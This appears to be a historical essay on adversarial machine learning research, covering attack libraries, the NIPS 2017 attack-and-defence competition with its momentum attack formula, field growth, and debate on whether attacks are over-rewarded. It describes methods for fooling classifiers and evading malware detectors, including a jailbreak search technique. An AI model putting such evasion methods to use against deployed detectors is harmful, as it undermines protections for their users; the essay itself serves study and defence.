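Machine learning mainly took the threat model from security, and soon turned it into a benchmark. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes a "standard" threat model in which researchers call a network robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of altered test pictures, and adds that nobody is sure how this applies to deployed systems. Carlini thinks his paper did much to make norm limits the usual way to set up an attack, and regrets not saying that other attacks matter too.

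Security researchers adopted the public datasets and the practice of comparing each new attack with earlier ones. According to Carlini, papers before 2016 often presented a new attack without such a comparison.

### Preprints and shared software

Preprints let attackers respond before a conference met. Carlini and Wagner's attack was public in August 2016, nine months before it was presented at IEEE S&P. In February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner posted their attacks on defences that were due to be presented at ICLR about three months later.

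Free software removed another delay. In *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) explain that if each team writes its own version of an attack, a reader can't tell whether high accuracy means that the model is robust or that the attack has a bug. CleverHans offered tested versions for everyone to use. Version 2.1.0 had eleven attacks and one defence, adversarial training. The report's 26 authors came from both communities. They asked users to report the version number with every result, and promised to raise its first digit whenever a bug fix changed any benchmark figure.

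*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) supplied more than 15 attacks that worked with six deep-learning frameworks, because code for many attacks was missing or worked with only one. It tunes each attack to find the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible on each picture, keeping the smallest perturbation and averaging over pictures. Biggio and Roli consider this kind of average a poor security test. The library can also combine one model's predictions with another model's gradients, which gets around a defence that has no usable gradients, much as backward pass differentiable approximation does.

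Security researchers had also built such tools. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists AdversariaLib, from Biggio and Roli's university in Cagliari, alongside CleverHans. But Goodfellow recommended CleverHans to newcomers in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), telling them they could be sure their model was robust to the best known attacks if they benchmarked with it. That was too optimistic, because a library can't supply an attack adapted to a new defence.

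### The NIPS 2017 competition

Another remedy for weak self-testing is to have outsiders attack the defence, and Google Brain organised a competition for NIPS 2017 to do this. According to its report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, a contest is not a proof, but it resembles real security much more closely than a test by the defence's own designers.

The competition had three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The attackers could not query the defences while making their pictures, so they depended on transfer. The organisers collected 5,000 new pictures with ImageNet labels and kept them secret so nobody could tune a program to them. For each batch of 100 pictures, they drew an L-infinity budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255, and each program had 500 seconds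 per batch. An attack scored a point for each picture on which it fooled a defence, and a defence scored a point for each correct label. After three practice rounds, the final on 1 October 2017 had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing won all three tracks. Its attack, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes, adds a running total of past gradients to the basic iterative method:

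gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ loss / ‖∇ₓ loss‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

Dividing the slopes by the sum of their absolute values puts every step on the same scale, and μ, which the team set to 1, controls how much of the running total carries over to the next step. Suppose one pixel's scaled slopes over three steps are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. The ordinary method moves the pixel up, down and down. With momentum, the running totals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the pixel moves up each time. The team argued that the ordinary method gets stuck in places where only the attacked network is wrong, while momentum keeps the attack moving in directions that stay consistent across steps. The team attacked eight networks at once by averaging the networks' logits.

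This attack fooled the defences on 78.2% of pictures on average, compared with 34.6% for the fast gradient sign method. The team's targeted attack scored 40.2%. The team had not seen targeted examples transfer between networks, so it attacked a few public ones, presumably hoping that other teams had built their defences on them.

The winning defence, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), uses a second network to clean each picture before classification. Small errors in the cleaned pixels matter less than what the classifier makes of them, so the team trained the cleaner to minimise:

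‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

Here x is the original picture, x̂ is the cleaned version of its adversarial copy, and f is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. The team trained cleaners for four networks on 14 kinds of attack and averaged the four networks' logits.

| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Second place | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
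| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial training (organisers' baseline) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

A security researcher would read the last column first. The rules ranked defences by their average score over all attacks, including weak ones and targeted ones that seldom worked. The raw scores imply that 145 attacks counted, so an attack that fooled a defence on every picture would have lowered its score by only 0.7 points. Moraes would have won if the rules had ranked defences by their worst case. Even 53.6% overstates the protection, because an attacker could try several attacks on each picture.

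The baseline was a network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained. It won the first round, when its weights were secret, but did badly after the team made them public. Other teams could then compute gradients on it directly, and the Tsinghua attackers included it among their eight networks.

The competition gave later researchers defences to test their attacks against. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) rebuilt the top three defences and the official baselines. Its attack fooled them 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack. *CAAD 2018* (2018), written for a successor contest, starts from the 2017 rules and solutions.

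### Growth and spread

Researchers soon applied the methods beyond images and sound. Some attacked malware detectors, which security researchers had evaded years earlier, and Biggio and Roli complain that these newer papers treated the threat as novel. For text, an early program called textfool swapped words for synonyms. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents whose strange behaviour made game-playing agents lose. Researchers have since borrowed methods between these fields too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks a malware detector with GCG, a gradient search best known for jailbreaking language models, but accepts that a real attacker might make random changes instead.

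In December 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject posted to arXiv, the main preprint server, in the previous two years, or about one every five days. Carlini (2018) kept a list that had passed 1,000 papers by November 2019 and had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list using a classifier trained on the old entries, and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, about eight a day.

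These figures cover more than adversarial examples. The Waseda list accepts any paper that its classifier rates at least 40% likely to belong, and recent entries include papers on data poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection against robots. Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers from ten years to build AutoAdvExBench, and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. Of these, 1,652 might describe defences. They set the filter for defences to let doubtful papers through, so the true number is probably lower. Still, no plausible correction would change the conclusion that a niche became a large field.

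### Are attacks over-rewarded?

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field rewards people more for finding weaknesses than for fixing them. Zhang labelled the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. Security venues had published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, and AI venues had published 332 and 297. The gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021.

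| Venue | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| CCS | 1.95 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| CVPR | 4.64 |
| ECCV (vision) | 17.00 |

The contrast between security and general machine-learning conferences fits their stated aims. The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers is much less reliable, because leaving out a single review can nearly remove the imbalance or make it much larger. Together, the 16 reviews cite 1.4 attack papers per defence paper before duplicates are removed. The figure falls to 1.1 without the review on black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, and rises to 1.9 without the review on certified robustness, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The black-box review may also account for a good part of the vision figures.

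The sample is also limited to work that reviewers chose to cite, and it under-represents recent work. The labels required judgement. For example, Zhang counts tools that hide people from face recognition as attacks, although their users would call them protection. The sample also mixes adversarial examples with privacy attacks, model theft and jailbreaks. Zhang looked at 21 other surveys and found an average of 2.15 attacks per defence, but could compute a ratio for only 15 of them.

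A count of papers can't show what conferences reward without figures for how many attack and defence papers researchers submitted and how many were accepted.

Zhang's account of the incentives is more persuasive than the count. An attack paper only has to show that one system fails once, while a defence paper has to show that its method stops every attack, across models and datasets, without making the system slow or inaccurate. A later attack can still overturn that result. Companies also have reasons to keep their defences private, so published work would lean towards attacks even if what people did in practice did not.

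Zhang considers two replies. The first is that a field needs many attack papers because it has to map the threats before it can defend against them. Zhang answers that the gap should then have narrowed as the field matured, and instead it widened. That answer is inconclusive, because new subjects kept arriving, each with its own period of exploration, so the combined figures could show a growing gap even if the gap was narrowing in every older subject. Zhang accepts a milder version, in which some areas still need attacks and others, including adversarial examples, have had enough. The second reply is that plenty of defences exist but the field lacks the engineering to make them practical, since they are costly to install or slow the system down. Zhang grants much of this too, and widens the proposal to cover deployment and maintenance, but offers no specific change to the incentives.

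Carlini, who breaks image defences, estimated in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each received between 50 and 100 defence papers a year, far more than the available experts could review. Some flawed defences were accepted because no expert reviewed them. Designers had little reason to attack their own work seriously, since a successful attack would give them a negative result that no conference would publish. Reviewers also wanted defences that worked in every threat model, so they rejected honest papers with narrower claims, which Carlini thinks the field needs.

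Attacks on defences weren't easy to publish either. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually regard breaking one defence as a contribution, which is why the published attacks break eight, ten or thirteen at a time. There can therefore be far too many attack papers but too few of the attacks that matter most to a defence's users. On this evidence, increasing the rewards for the kind of defences that conferences already accepted would have made matters worse, and rewarding careful tests, including ones with disappointing results, would have helped more.

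### A conference for both communities

In 2023 the two communities got a conference of their own, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Its first chairs were Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot, who had both helped design defensive distillation. Papernot (2022) wrote in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* that one aim was a "unified, coherent scientific community". The first meeting was in Raleigh, North Carolina, and dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)* lists later ones in Toronto and Copenhagen.

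IEEE's call for papers invited attacks and defences, but also position papers and reviews that organise existing knowledge, formats that suit work re-examining old results. Three of the 16 reviews in Zhang's sample appeared at SaTML, including one on pitfalls in testing black-box attacks. In 2024 a runner-up for the conference's paper award, by Edoardo Debenedetti, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, criticised the usual measure of such attacks, their total number of queries. A system that screens for malware or harmful content may suspend an account after a few bad submissions, so an attacker cares much more about the queries the system flags than about the ones it lets through.
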